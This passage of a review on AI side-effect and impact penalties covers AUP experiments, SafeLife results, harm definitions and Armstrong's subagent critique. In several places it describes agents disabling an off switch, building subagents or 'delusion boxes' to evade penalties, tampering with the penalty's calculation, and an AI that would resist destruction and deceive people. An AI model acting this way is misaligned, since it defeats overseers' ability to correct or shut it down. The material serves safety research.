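| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

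The agent without a penalty passed Offset and Interference because it had nothing to gain by returning the vase or blocking the pallet. Only a badly designed penalty gives an agent a reason to do these things. When AUP used the starting state as its baseline, it blocked the pallet to keep the grid as it was. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, it put the vase back on the belt.

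Three versions of AUP failed Correction. The one that counted only losses disabled the switch because staying on doesn't reduce what an agent can attain. The version without a model failed because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. With the discount γ at 0.996, as in these tests, staying on forever is worth 250. The agent can collect all 250 if it disables the switch now, or 249 if it waits one step first. The penalty is only 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. The version with the starting-state baseline had a similar problem, since in the starting state the agent could still disable the switch.

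Relative reachability, which counted only losses and used inaction from the start as its baseline, failed the Correction and Offset grids. AUP also failed Correction when the researchers made it count only losses, and it failed Offset when they gave it the same baseline. The researchers therefore attribute much of AUP's lead to these two differences in design, though they did not test relative reachability with AUP's versions of them.

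They also found that the version without a model never finished by reaching the goal if λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can't collect any more auxiliary reward. The penalty before scaling then equals all the auxiliary reward the agent could have attained. AUP divides by that same amount, so the scaled penalty is λ and the agent is left with 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default weight and negative if λ is above 1. This version left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1, the range in which reaching the goal reduced its reward.

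### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test world based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three of its neighbours are alive. Removing a single cell can therefore destroy a whole pattern or make it spread.

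The agent walks around the grid and can create or remove living cells next to it. It must build patterns in marked areas or remove red cells, then leave through an exit. Green patterns are often in the way, and disturbing them doesn't affect the agent's reward. Some levels have *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't rely on memorizing one layout.

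SafeLife scores side effects by comparing the green cells with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing. Because patterns keep changing, it averages each cell over 1,000 steps after the run, once with the agent's actions and once without. It then calculates the *earth mover's distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, moving it ten squares as 0.96, and destroying it as 1. Researchers are supposed to use this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells instead of avoiding side effects in general.

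Wainwright and Eckersley tested a simple penalty that subtracts λ for every cell that differs from its starting state. The table gives the share of possible points the agents earned, and their side effects as a fraction of the most they could have caused:

| Task | λ | Points earned | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 0 | 48% | 0.35 | None possible |
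| Build patterns | 1 | 42% | 0.21 | None possible |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | None possible |
| Remove patterns | 1 | 70% | 0.19 | None possible |
| Build, with spawners | 0 | 48% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Build, with spawners | 1 | 29% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Remove, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove, with spawners | 1 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduced side effects by 30 to 40% and the agents lost little reward. It worked badly with spawners because new yellow cells kept adding to the penalty whatever the agent did. In the last row, the agent destroyed the yellow patterns to bring the grid closer to its starting state, which is the same interference as taking the sushi. In a fifth kind of level, where the agent only had to find the exit, a λ of 0.1 lowered its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

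### Attainable utility in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks in 2020, using a single auxiliary reward that a neural network computed from what the agent saw. The researchers raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. If the penalty is too heavy early on, the agent learns to do nothing before it has learned the task. They compared AUP with the same learning method without a penalty, and with a simple penalty for cells that differed from their starting state:

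| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Simple penalty, relative to AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
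| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty had an advantage in the first three tasks because nothing there changes unless the agent changes it, so penalizing every changed cell is close to penalizing the hidden score. But the simple penalty also penalizes an agent for moving a crate that it could move back, while AUP hardly penalizes this. This may be why AUP always earned more reward. With spawners, the simple penalty made the agent wander and achieve nothing, while AUP still worked.

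Surprisingly, an agent with a penalty earned more reward than one without it on two of the tasks. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn faster. This advantage might disappear for an agent that had already found the best policy, since a penalty can't raise the maximum reward for the task.

### More varied training environments

In the comparison above, each agent trained in eight environments, and the researchers scored it in those same eight. In a second experiment, they varied this number on the first task:

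| Training environments | Side effects without a penalty | Side effects with AUP | Reward without a penalty | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 | 2.19 | 31.4 | 30.9 |
| 16 | 4.45 | 2.89 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| 32 | 4.12 | 3.01 | 33.5 | 25.5 |
| A new one for every run | 5.04 | 3.93 | 32.1 | 26.1 |

For scale, disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the side effect score. AUP reduced side effects by 48% with eight environments but by only 22% when every run took place in a new one. That last row is the most relevant to an agent that must work in unfamiliar places. The researchers suspect that a single number can't capture enough about so many environments. When they let the network use 16 numbers, the reduction was still about 22%, but the agent earned as much reward as it did without a penalty.

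The result in the first row also varied between experiments. AUP left 52% of the side effects in this experiment and 28% in the earlier one, with the same task and default settings. The researchers generated the environments at random, and their data suggest that AUP's performance varies with the environment.

The settings also mattered more in SafeLife than in the small grids. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced side effects from 2.19 to 0.99 but cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1. With λ at 5, the agent stopped moving. Going from one auxiliary reward to four raised side effects to 3.77 and lowered the reward to 9.6, whereas adding auxiliary rewards in the small grids had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. The researchers could not explain the SafeLife result.

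### A separate agent for safety

A reward penalty usually has to be learned again for each task. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, instead trained a second agent whose only goal was to avoid side effects. The first agent does the task, and its training discourages it from choosing very different actions from the second:

training loss = task loss + β · distance(task agent's choices, safety agent's choices)

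Training minimizes this loss. The distance compares how likely the two agents are to take each action in the same situation, and β sets how much the distance counts in the loss. For example, if the task agent would walk through a green pattern 90% of the time and the safety agent 10%, the distance is large, and training makes the task agent more likely to go around.

Because the safety agent has no information about the task, designers can reuse it. Miret and colleagues trained one to guide an agent that removed patterns in a world without spawners, then used it unchanged for an agent that built patterns in a world with them. They also did the reverse. For building patterns, the reused safety agents worked about as well as a reward penalty. For removing patterns in a changing world, the agent with a reward penalty caused few side effects but failed at the task, while all the versions of SARL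 learned to do it.

These agents faced 100 levels they had not trained on, which is a harder test than the main AUP comparison. However, the researchers reported the version of each agent that finished those levels fastest, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. The safety agent also learned from SafeLife's own measure of impact. The results therefore show that caution can transfer between tasks in one world, but they do not show that it transfers to a world with different rules or different things to protect.

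### Robots and groups of agents

Several robots can cause a side effect together that none would cause alone. One robot carrying a large shelf through a warehouse corridor is no problem, but several at once can block the way for people. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide the penalty for such an effect among the robots. Their method asks how much lower the penalty could have been if one robot had carried something else while the others stayed the same. Leaving out a tiny constant, each robot's blame score is:

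blame score = ½ · (highest possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty this robot could have achieved)

The method then divides the current penalty in proportion to these scores. Suppose the highest possible penalty is 10 and the current one is 6. Robot A could have lowered it to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, but robot B could not have lowered it. Their scores are 7 and 5, so A receives a penalty of 3.5 and B receives 2.5. Robot B is therefore penalized for an effect it could not have reduced.

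This method reduced side effects more than the alternatives in simulations with up to 100 robots, set in a warehouse, a kitchen and an underwater world with coral. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested it on two real TurtleBots, small wheeled robots that made deliveries around a room. The robots were in situations that counted as side effects 40.3% of the time without a penalty and 10.3% with it. With an older method, which combined each robot's task reward with a measure of care for the others, the figure was 46.8%, worse than with no penalty. The room's layout made some side effects unavoidable.

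The monitor that assigns the blame must already have information about which effects are bad and how bad they are. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot learns this from people. The robot chooses which situations to ask about and what kind of answer to request, such as approving an action, correcting it or choosing the safer of two. It then learns to predict whether an action has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, and assigns a penalty of 0, 5 or 10 respectively.

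One test used a simulated city where walking on grass was a mild side effect and walking on wet grass a severe one. The method raised the robot's average cost of reaching its goal from 36 to 49, close to the 51 of a robot that knew the true penalties. It generally led to fewer side effects than other ways of choosing questions, or about as many. The feedback came from recorded demonstrations and eye movements of human players for an Atari game, and from a program in the other three tests. The method assumes that every answer is immediate and correct, and the researchers have not yet tested it with users.

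*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) also tested a penalty on groups of language models, in which agents do each other favours that can harm a team that isn't present. Among favours designed to have this risk, the penalty reduced the share that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also lowered the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Some of the improvement therefore came from helping less. The results suggest that automatic reports of errors caused by earlier edits can instead help agents keep granting favours, but more safely.

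These three penalties require somebody to identify the harm, either beforehand or through feedback. Part of AUP's appeal was that nobody had to specify what the agent should leave alone. Some recent work keeps this more general approach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts AUP's formula for language models in text games and coding. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* has an agent imagine situations, estimate the value of different states in them, and use those values to judge its actions. This method aims to penalize only negative effects. In the small grids, the AUP agent disabled its off switch when the penalty counted only losses, so penalizing only negative effects should be tested wherever people may want to shut the agent down.

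### More capable agents

Researchers can only test for side effects they have thought of. They knew in advance that green patterns and crates mattered, even though they hid this from the agent. A good score is evidence that a general penalty can protect something the agent has no specific instructions about, but it doesn't measure how much else an agent would damage where nobody has a complete list of what matters.

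The agents also had few ways to cause harm. An agent in SafeLife can walk, push crates, and create or destroy cells, but it can't persuade anyone, earn money or copy itself to another computer. If it doesn't acquire power, that may be because the game offers none. The Correction grid is more informative, because an agent there gains by avoiding shutdown. But AUP passed it only with a perfect model that let it foresee the shutdown, and an agent in the real world would have to learn its model and might get it wrong.

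*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. This often protects other people's options too, because a destroyed green pattern is gone for everyone. The agent is alone in the SafeLife tests, so they can't show what happens when protecting its options doesn't protect other people's.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* warns developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty." After a serious mistake in a simulation, researchers can adjust λ and start again. Turner argues in the 2022 dissertation that such trial and error can't deal with risks of human extinction, because people would not get a second attempt.

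## Can impact be defined without saying what matters?

The SafeLife results for attainable utility preservation (AUP) support the hope that designers can measure impact without first working out what people value. Doing so is difficult because people may care a lot about one change and not at all about another of the same size.

### A plant that releases poison or oxygen

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward for the rate of production and can choose among several reactions, each with different waste products. To limit side effects, the designers penalize it for the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that is not running. Some of the possible waste is toxic, and some, such as oxygen, is harmless.

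Suppose two reactions both earn a reward of 10, but one releases 1 kilogram of poison and the other 5 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty weight of λ per kilogram released, the first is worth 10 − λ and the second 10 − 5λ. The AI therefore never prefers the oxygen reaction, whatever the penalty weight. It releases the poison if λ is between 0 and 10, and shuts down the plant if λ is higher.

Impact penalties can also discourage beneficial side effects. If the AI found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, people would want it to, but a general penalty would penalize this like any other change. Lindner and colleagues grant that such discoveries may be rare.

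Mass is a crude measure, and a measure based on lost options would sometimes work better. But AUP measures what the agent itself can still achieve, and a poison that harms only living things might not affect a machine's options. The penalty also depends on which auxiliary rewards the designers choose. If those rewards all depended only on how people behaved, an agent could replace everyone with robots that behaved the same way and receive little or no penalty.

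### Three requirements that conflict

Critics of impact measures doubt that any measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Meeting two of these requirements is easier. If the penalty for every action exceeds anything the agent could gain, the penalty needs no information about values and the agent causes no catastrophe, but the agent also does nothing useful. A small penalty on the mass of waste keeps the plant running but permits the poison. A full description of human values could make a penalty both safe and useful, but designers who had one could give it to the agent as its goal instead.

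The conflict arises because useful work can change the world as much as a catastrophe does. Curing a disease and spreading one both alter millions of lives, so a measure based only on the size of the change must permit both or prevent both. A strict penalty can also stop the agent from doing even ordinary tasks, because if almost every action makes people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, almost every action changes what it can attain. These problems don't prove that the three requirements are incompatible, since a measure could identify catastrophes by something other than their size.

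Turner suggests identifying them by the pursuit of power. Turner argues that an agent whose goal isn't to hurt people has a reason to hurt them mainly when doing so makes it better able to achieve its goal. Designers could penalize gains in that ability without any information about human values. However, this reply narrows the second requirement. It covers an AI that seizes control of a power grid, but not the AI in the chemical plant, which releases poison without gaining any power.

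Turner also proposes that when people say an event has an impact on someone, they mean it changes how well that person can achieve what they want. On this view, a broken vase matters because its owner can't easily repair it, and the exact position of its atoms is irrelevant. Impact therefore differs from person to person. Closing a mountain road has a large impact on someone who lives at the far end and none on someone who never uses it.

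Impact in this everyday sense depends on values. AUP avoids this dependence by using the agent's own attainable rewards as a stand-in for what people can achieve, which is why it might miss the poison.

### Telling the agent what may change

Designers can instead build some information about values into the measure. The most direct way is to weight some states or auxiliary rewards more heavily than others, so that poison counts for more than oxygen. Lindner and colleagues point out that these weights would have to be roughly right for every state the agent might bring about. A designer who forgets one of the poisons has the same problem as one who leaves the vase out of the reward.

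A robot can also ask people what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that changes only those features of its environment that it knows it may change. In the paper's example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet, and other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes.

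To avoid tedious questions, the robot first works out which features are relevant. It plans as if it could change anything, and finds that it would dirty the carpet. It then plans as if the carpet were off limits, and finds that it would move a box and open a door. It repeats this until no new features appear. One other box and one other door are not part of any plan, so the robot doesn't ask about them.

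If the robot can ask about only one feature, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose it already has a permitted route of 20 steps, while crossing the carpet would take 5 steps and going through the door would take 12. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off limits but the carpet would have been allowed, so the robot takes 15 more steps than necessary. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is only 8 extra steps, so it asks about the carpet. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, covers a robot that starts without a permitted route and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

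People have to answer only a few questions, but the robot needs a complete model of its world, divided into features that matter to those people. If the model recorded only the total mass of waste, the AI in the chemical plant would have no reason to ask about poison.

### Inferring preferences from a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* describes a way for a robot to learn preferences without asking questions. The robot considers what a person, Alice, might have wanted, simulates what she could have done before it arrived, and looks for the preferences that best explain the state of the room. If Alice had not cared about a vase in the middle of the room, she might well have knocked it over, so an unbroken vase is evidence that she cared. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a robot can take either a paved path or a carpet. If the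 carpet is pristine, people have probably avoided it on purpose, and the robot should too.

The researchers compared this method with two penalties in small simulated environments:

| Environment | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the robot's shortest path | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A toy train breaks if the robot steps on it | Fail | Pass | Pass |
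| Apples grow near a basket, and the robot has no stated task | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The train needs a battery, but the stated task is only to reach a door | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A vase stands far from Alice's route | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The robot with the simplest penalty immediately broke the moving train to keep it in the same place. In the battery test, both penalties counted using a battery as a side effect. The robot that inferred preferences saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, concluded that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the other battery.

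That robot broke the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so its being intact was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started and considered every possible starting point, it avoided the vase.

In these tests the robot had an exact model of its environment, and the researchers had chosen the features it considered, such as the number of broken vases. The method also needs an estimate of how long Alice had been active. If the estimate is too short, the robot learns little about her preferences. If it is too long, the robot still tends to learn what to leave alone, but it may infer that she hardly cared about the apples because she had collected so few.

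Even with a perfect estimate, the method can detect only preferences that people have acted on. People need oxygen in the air, for instance, but did not put it there, so the robot would not infer that they want it. The researchers think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

### Measuring what people can achieve

If impact on people is a change in what they can achieve, designers could try to measure that directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on how many different goals a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revise it and derive its form from a list of principles. With the parameter they recommend, a person's power is:

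power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals g, of C(g)²

C(g) is the person's chance of attaining goal g when they pursue it, discounted if attaining it takes time. Someone who can choose any one of eight outcomes with certainty has a power of 3 bits. Squaring the chances favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives a power of 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which offers four outcomes at 50% each, gives 0 bits.

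The AI needs a model of the world, a set of goals that people might have, and a model of how people with each goal would behave, including their mistakes. It doesn't have to know what anyone actually wants. Designers must also decide how much weight to give to the least powerful people and to the future. With the settings in the 2025 paper, no gain in one person's power can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. These decisions are value judgements, but far fewer are needed than for a list of everything that matters. In the chemical plant, poison that made people ill would lower their power, and oxygen would not.

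In a small 2025 test, Heitzig and Potham gave a robot the sole objective of increasing one person's power. A locked door blocked the person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside, though it had no information about where the person wanted to go. A penalty for changing the environment would have discouraged this.

Heitzig and Potham mainly treat human power as something for an AI to increase. They mention that designers could instead use it as a limit and forbid any plan that lowers it, though sometimes every available plan would lower it.

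Heitzig and Potham's analysis of simplified situations also predicts some behaviour that people might not want. The AI would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them reach their goals. The researchers are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the AI would do it only to increase people's power overall. Many people would object to the deception anyway, which suggests they value something this measure leaves out.

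### Counting only harm

An impact measure can also use people's values to count only the changes that leave someone worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how well off a person is with how well off the same person would have been if the agent had taken a default action:

harm = the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U is the person's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for them. If the agent's action makes the person better off, the harm is 0.

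In their main example, half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, and half of those it kills would have recovered without it. Here the default is no treatment:

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 50% | 80% | 80% |
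| Change in that chance | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

An impact penalty based on the change in the chance of survival is the same for both treatments. Suppose survival is worth 1 and λ is 2. Either treatment is then worth 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2, and no treatment is worth 0.5, so the agent treats nobody. With a penalty on harm instead, the agent chooses treatment 1 at any λ above 0.

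To calculate the harm, the agent needs the patient's utility, a default action and a causal model of the treatments. Survival statistics are not enough because they are identical for the two treatments. Richens and colleagues also applied their definition to a model of the drug aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that worked best on average, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

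*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than one the person could otherwise have had. The level depends on custom, as do the boundaries between people. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

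The verdict also depends on which options the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it swerves into a fence and injures the driver, Bob. If its only alternative was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the collision would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both the stationary car and the fence if the car had warned him. If the model includes a warning as an option, and Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him.

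Beckers and colleagues object that comparing against a default action can miss harm, as when a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives a harm of 0, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, is too hard to compute for anything but simple models, and can't handle their drug example, where the dose can take any value in a range. Beckers and colleagues expect the models people need in practice to be small. That may be true for a model of one car crash, but it is less likely for an agent that has to predict the harm from everything it might do.

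## Can an agent keep its penalty low and still cause a large change?

Even when a penalty counts the right changes, the agent treats it as a second number to optimise. The agent can keep the penalty low by changing little or by acting so that the measure misses the changes, and it will choose whichever plan scores best.

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who had helped propose low-impact AI five years earlier, worked out the best-known way to defeat the measure. The agent builds a second agent, called a *subagent*, to do what the first would be penalized for doing.

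### A robot that builds a helper

Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) describes a robot in a grid with a very long corridor. The robot earns its reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and any robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

To discourage this, the designers use attainable utility preservation (AUP) with one auxiliary reward, for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from a glowing square and needs a third move to teleport, so if a reward n moves away is worth 0.9ⁿ, the auxiliary reward is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. Moving one step closer would raise this to 0.81, and AUP would penalize the difference. With a high penalty weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor,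 always two moves from a glowing square, and never steps on one.

So far the penalty works. But suppose the robot can build a subagent from parts lying nearby:

1. The robot builds the subagent while staying two moves from a glowing square. Going there itself is still its fastest way to the red button, so the auxiliary reward is still worth 0.73 and the robot pays nothing.
2. It programs the subagent to keep out of the way if the robot heads for the red button, and otherwise to do as it likes.
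3. It switches the subagent on and does nothing from then on. With a stepwise baseline, doing nothing is always free.
4. The subagent steps on a glowing square and teleports to the blue button, and the robot collects its reward.

This works because AUP measures what the robot could achieve if it dropped its task and pursued the auxiliary reward. The robot never does that, so the subagent's behavior in that imagined case need not match what it actually does. A powerful subagent can also change what the robot is able to do. If the penalty counts only gains in the robot's abilities, the subagent can take the robot apart. If the penalty also counts losses, the subagent can commit to taking the robot to the red button whenever the robot asks, since the robot never asks.

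Designers might try to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but they would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, compares the subagent to a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and the same is true of a machine that can only go straight.

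The robot has to give up some control over the subagent. If the subagent would obey its order to go to the red button, reaching the button would count as the robot's own ability.

### Which penalties a subagent defeats

The same program gets around relative reachability with a stepwise baseline. Suppose the room contains a vase. After switching the subagent on, the robot can still reach every state with a whole vase, because the subagent would keep out of its way. If the robot then stands still, the subagent can break the vase. The robot incurs no penalty for this, because its latest action was to do nothing, which is also the baseline.

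Rollouts can close this gap if they simulate the robot doing nothing. The comparison made when the subagent is switched on then includes everything the subagent will do while the robot stands still, which is what will really happen. If the rollouts assume the robot does something else, the subagent can see that the robot isn't doing that and act freely.

The baseline of inaction from the start is harder to get around. In a second grid, the robot starts eight moves from the red button and is penalized if it gets closer. The short way to the blue button passes near the red one, so the robot has to take a detour of 28 moves. A subagent can take the short way in nine, because the penalty depends on how soon the robot itself could reach the red button. Building the subagent is therefore worthwhile if the building takes fewer than 19 moves. The penalty still keeps the subagent from stepping on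 the red button, since the robot could then earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting, but it no longer limits the pair's ability to reach that button.

Penalties for losses hold up better with this baseline. If the robot has to give the subagent its only pair of legs, it can no longer reach the red button, and it pays for that unless the subagent obeys its orders. A subagent that broke the vase would also cost the robot something, because the vase would still be whole in the baseline. Armstrong's conclusions, with the stepwise column assuming no matching rollouts, are:

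| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in what the agent could do | Defeated | Mostly defeated |
| Losses in what the agent could do | Defeated | Still works |
| Changes in chosen facts about the world (coarse-graining) | Defeated | Still works |

Armstrong considers subagents a worse problem for AUP than for relative reachability. AUP was meant to keep an agent from gaining power, and a subagent mostly defeats that purpose. Relative reachability was meant to keep states within reach. It still does so when the baseline is inaction from the start, but it never limited gains in power.

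A penalty that counts both gains and losses is harder to evade, but evasion is still possible. Armstrong compares the agent to a person who must keep little cash but always be able to get more, so they spend the cash and keep a bank card. An agent may not need a subagent to evade the penalty. If the robot could disable its own ability to turn while walking, it could pass close to the red button without ever becoming able to reach it quickly.

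These are constructed examples, and Armstrong says only that in other cases an agent under AUP could "probably" build a suitable subagent. With many auxiliary rewards, the subagent would have to satisfy many conditions at once. But it would only have to bring the penalty below what the agent would otherwise incur, not to zero.

Turner proved in 2018 that an action that changes how well an agent can pursue its own goal also changes how well it could pursue at least one other goal. The proof covers every goal a computer could represent, but designers can use only some of them. It also covers only what the agent itself could do, so it does not rule out a subagent acting on the agent's behalf.

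### Using the task as its own penalty

Turner, replying to Armstrong's *Appendix*, called the mismatch between an agent's measured and actual power the main open problem for impact measures. Flo, a contributor to the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that the subagent would be so free, since it would have to keep balancing what the original agent could attain. Armstrong answered that this constrains the subagent only mildly, because the penalty counts the original agent's power but not the subagent's.

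Turner proposed fixing this by replacing the auxiliary rewards with the task reward. The agent would try to do its task while being penalized for any increase in its ability to do that task. An agent usually seeks power because power helps with its goal, so penalizing gains in that ability should remove its reason to seek power. A subagent would have to hold the agent back from the reward it was built to obtain in order to keep the measured ability low.

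Armstrong found a way around this too, using a trick that the commenter Ofer had described earlier. Suppose the subagent takes ten steps to build. The agent programs it to waste one step if the agent builds it without a pause, and to waste none if the agent pauses once. Whether the agent works or pauses at a given step, the subagent will then start work after 11 steps. The agent can attain the same reward either way, so it incurs no penalty for any of the ten steps. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing, which also incurs no penalty.

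Turner largely agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent can evade AUP if it can restrict its own future actions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the idea behind the fix, which Turner had compared to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or buy better steel. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming better able to cure it.

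### Many small effects

Ofer's trick lets an agent take every step of a large plan without a penalty. An agent can also do a lot of damage through steps that each carry a small penalty, if it ignores the penalties it has already accumulated. Suppose pressing a button carries a penalty of 0.1 and has a 50% chance of earning a reward of 0.5. The agent needs two presses on average, so it expects to gain 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by pressing until it succeeds. After 20 failures its penalties total 2, but it still expects to gain 0.3 by continuing, so it presses again.

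In Turner's 2018 version of AUP, past penalties counted against any further action, while doing nothing still carried no penalty. After three failures, the agent's penalties would total 0.3 and it would have nothing to gain by continuing. This stops the agent from accumulating small penalties, but not from taking steps with a penalty of zero.

Several agents can also cause a large change together when each has only a small effect. If 1,000 agents each take a thousandth of the water in a lake, they empty it, though no single agent makes much difference. Armstrong and Levinstein relied on the same fact when they divided the coordinates for an asteroid laser between two AIs. To prevent harmful combinations, they suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. That would remove an AI's reason to coordinate with others, but the 1,000 agents could empty the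 lake without coordinating.

Armstrong and Levinstein call their suggestion a patch for one problem. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of more objections, which may happen before the idea is safe. They would prefer a proof that no problems remain, but they don't have one.

### Changing how the penalty is calculated

In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals, the agent calculates the penalty by estimating what would happen with and without itself. If it can modify itself, it might change the part that makes these estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the argument that an agent wanting a low impact now will make sure its future versions want one too, because this depends on exactly how the designers define the penalty.

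For example, if the definition refers to the output of a particular piece of hardware, the agent can lower the penalty by altering that hardware. The definition may also overlook a program that processes camera images before the estimator receives them. The agent could then change the penalty by changing that program, without touching the estimator.

Turner has described a similar problem with AUP and relative reachability. An agent could build a "delusion box", a device that holds its attainable auxiliary rewards constant, and then gain power without being penalized. Agents in the grid and SafeLife experiments could not rewrite themselves or build such devices, so good results in those experiments are not evidence against these arguments.

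### Effects the agent's model leaves out

An impact penalty doesn't count a change that the agent's model of the world leaves out. In answer to Turner's 2019 question *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna described the difficulty of deciding what to include. With a very detailed model, the penalty would count changes nobody cares about, such as those in the positions of air molecules. If the agent perceived only what people perceive, the penalty would leave out those changes, but it might also miss a poisonous gas that people can't see or smell.

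Effects that are hard to predict raise a similar problem. People generally don't hold someone responsible for the distant consequences of taking a different route to work. But Krakovna argued that if designers exempted such effects from the penalty, the agent might cause them on purpose. Limiting the agent's ability to predict consequences would prevent this but also make it less useful.

Turner replied that AUP is less exposed to irrelevant detail because it measures what the agent can achieve. Suppose one action rotates a distant shell of the universe that nobody can reach, and another ruins the Earth. Under relative reachability, the rotation has the largest possible impact because no state with the old arrangement can be reached anymore. But the rotation hardly affects what anyone can achieve, so AUP correctly treats it as the smaller impact. Shah thought relative reachability could do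 the same if it tracked only selected features of the world, but someone would then have to select them.

### Do catastrophes come from seeking power?

In making the case for continuing with AUP, Turner argues that an agent has little reason to harm people except to gain power for its own goal. Turner calls this the catastrophic convergence conjecture. Turner also assumes that people can recover from most mistakes as long as they keep control over the future.

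A penalty on gains in power would not have to be exact. Suppose a reasonable plan earns 0.5 and has an impact of 1, while every catastrophic plan earns at most 1 and has an impact of at least 10. The reasonable plan is better than doing nothing once λ, the weight on the penalty, falls below 0.5, but a catastrophic plan is better than doing nothing only if λ is below 0.1. Designers who start with a high λ and lower it in small steps would get the reasonable plan before a catastrophic one became worthwhile. This depends on the gap between the two impacts, which a subagent could remove by hiding the impact of the catastrophic plan.

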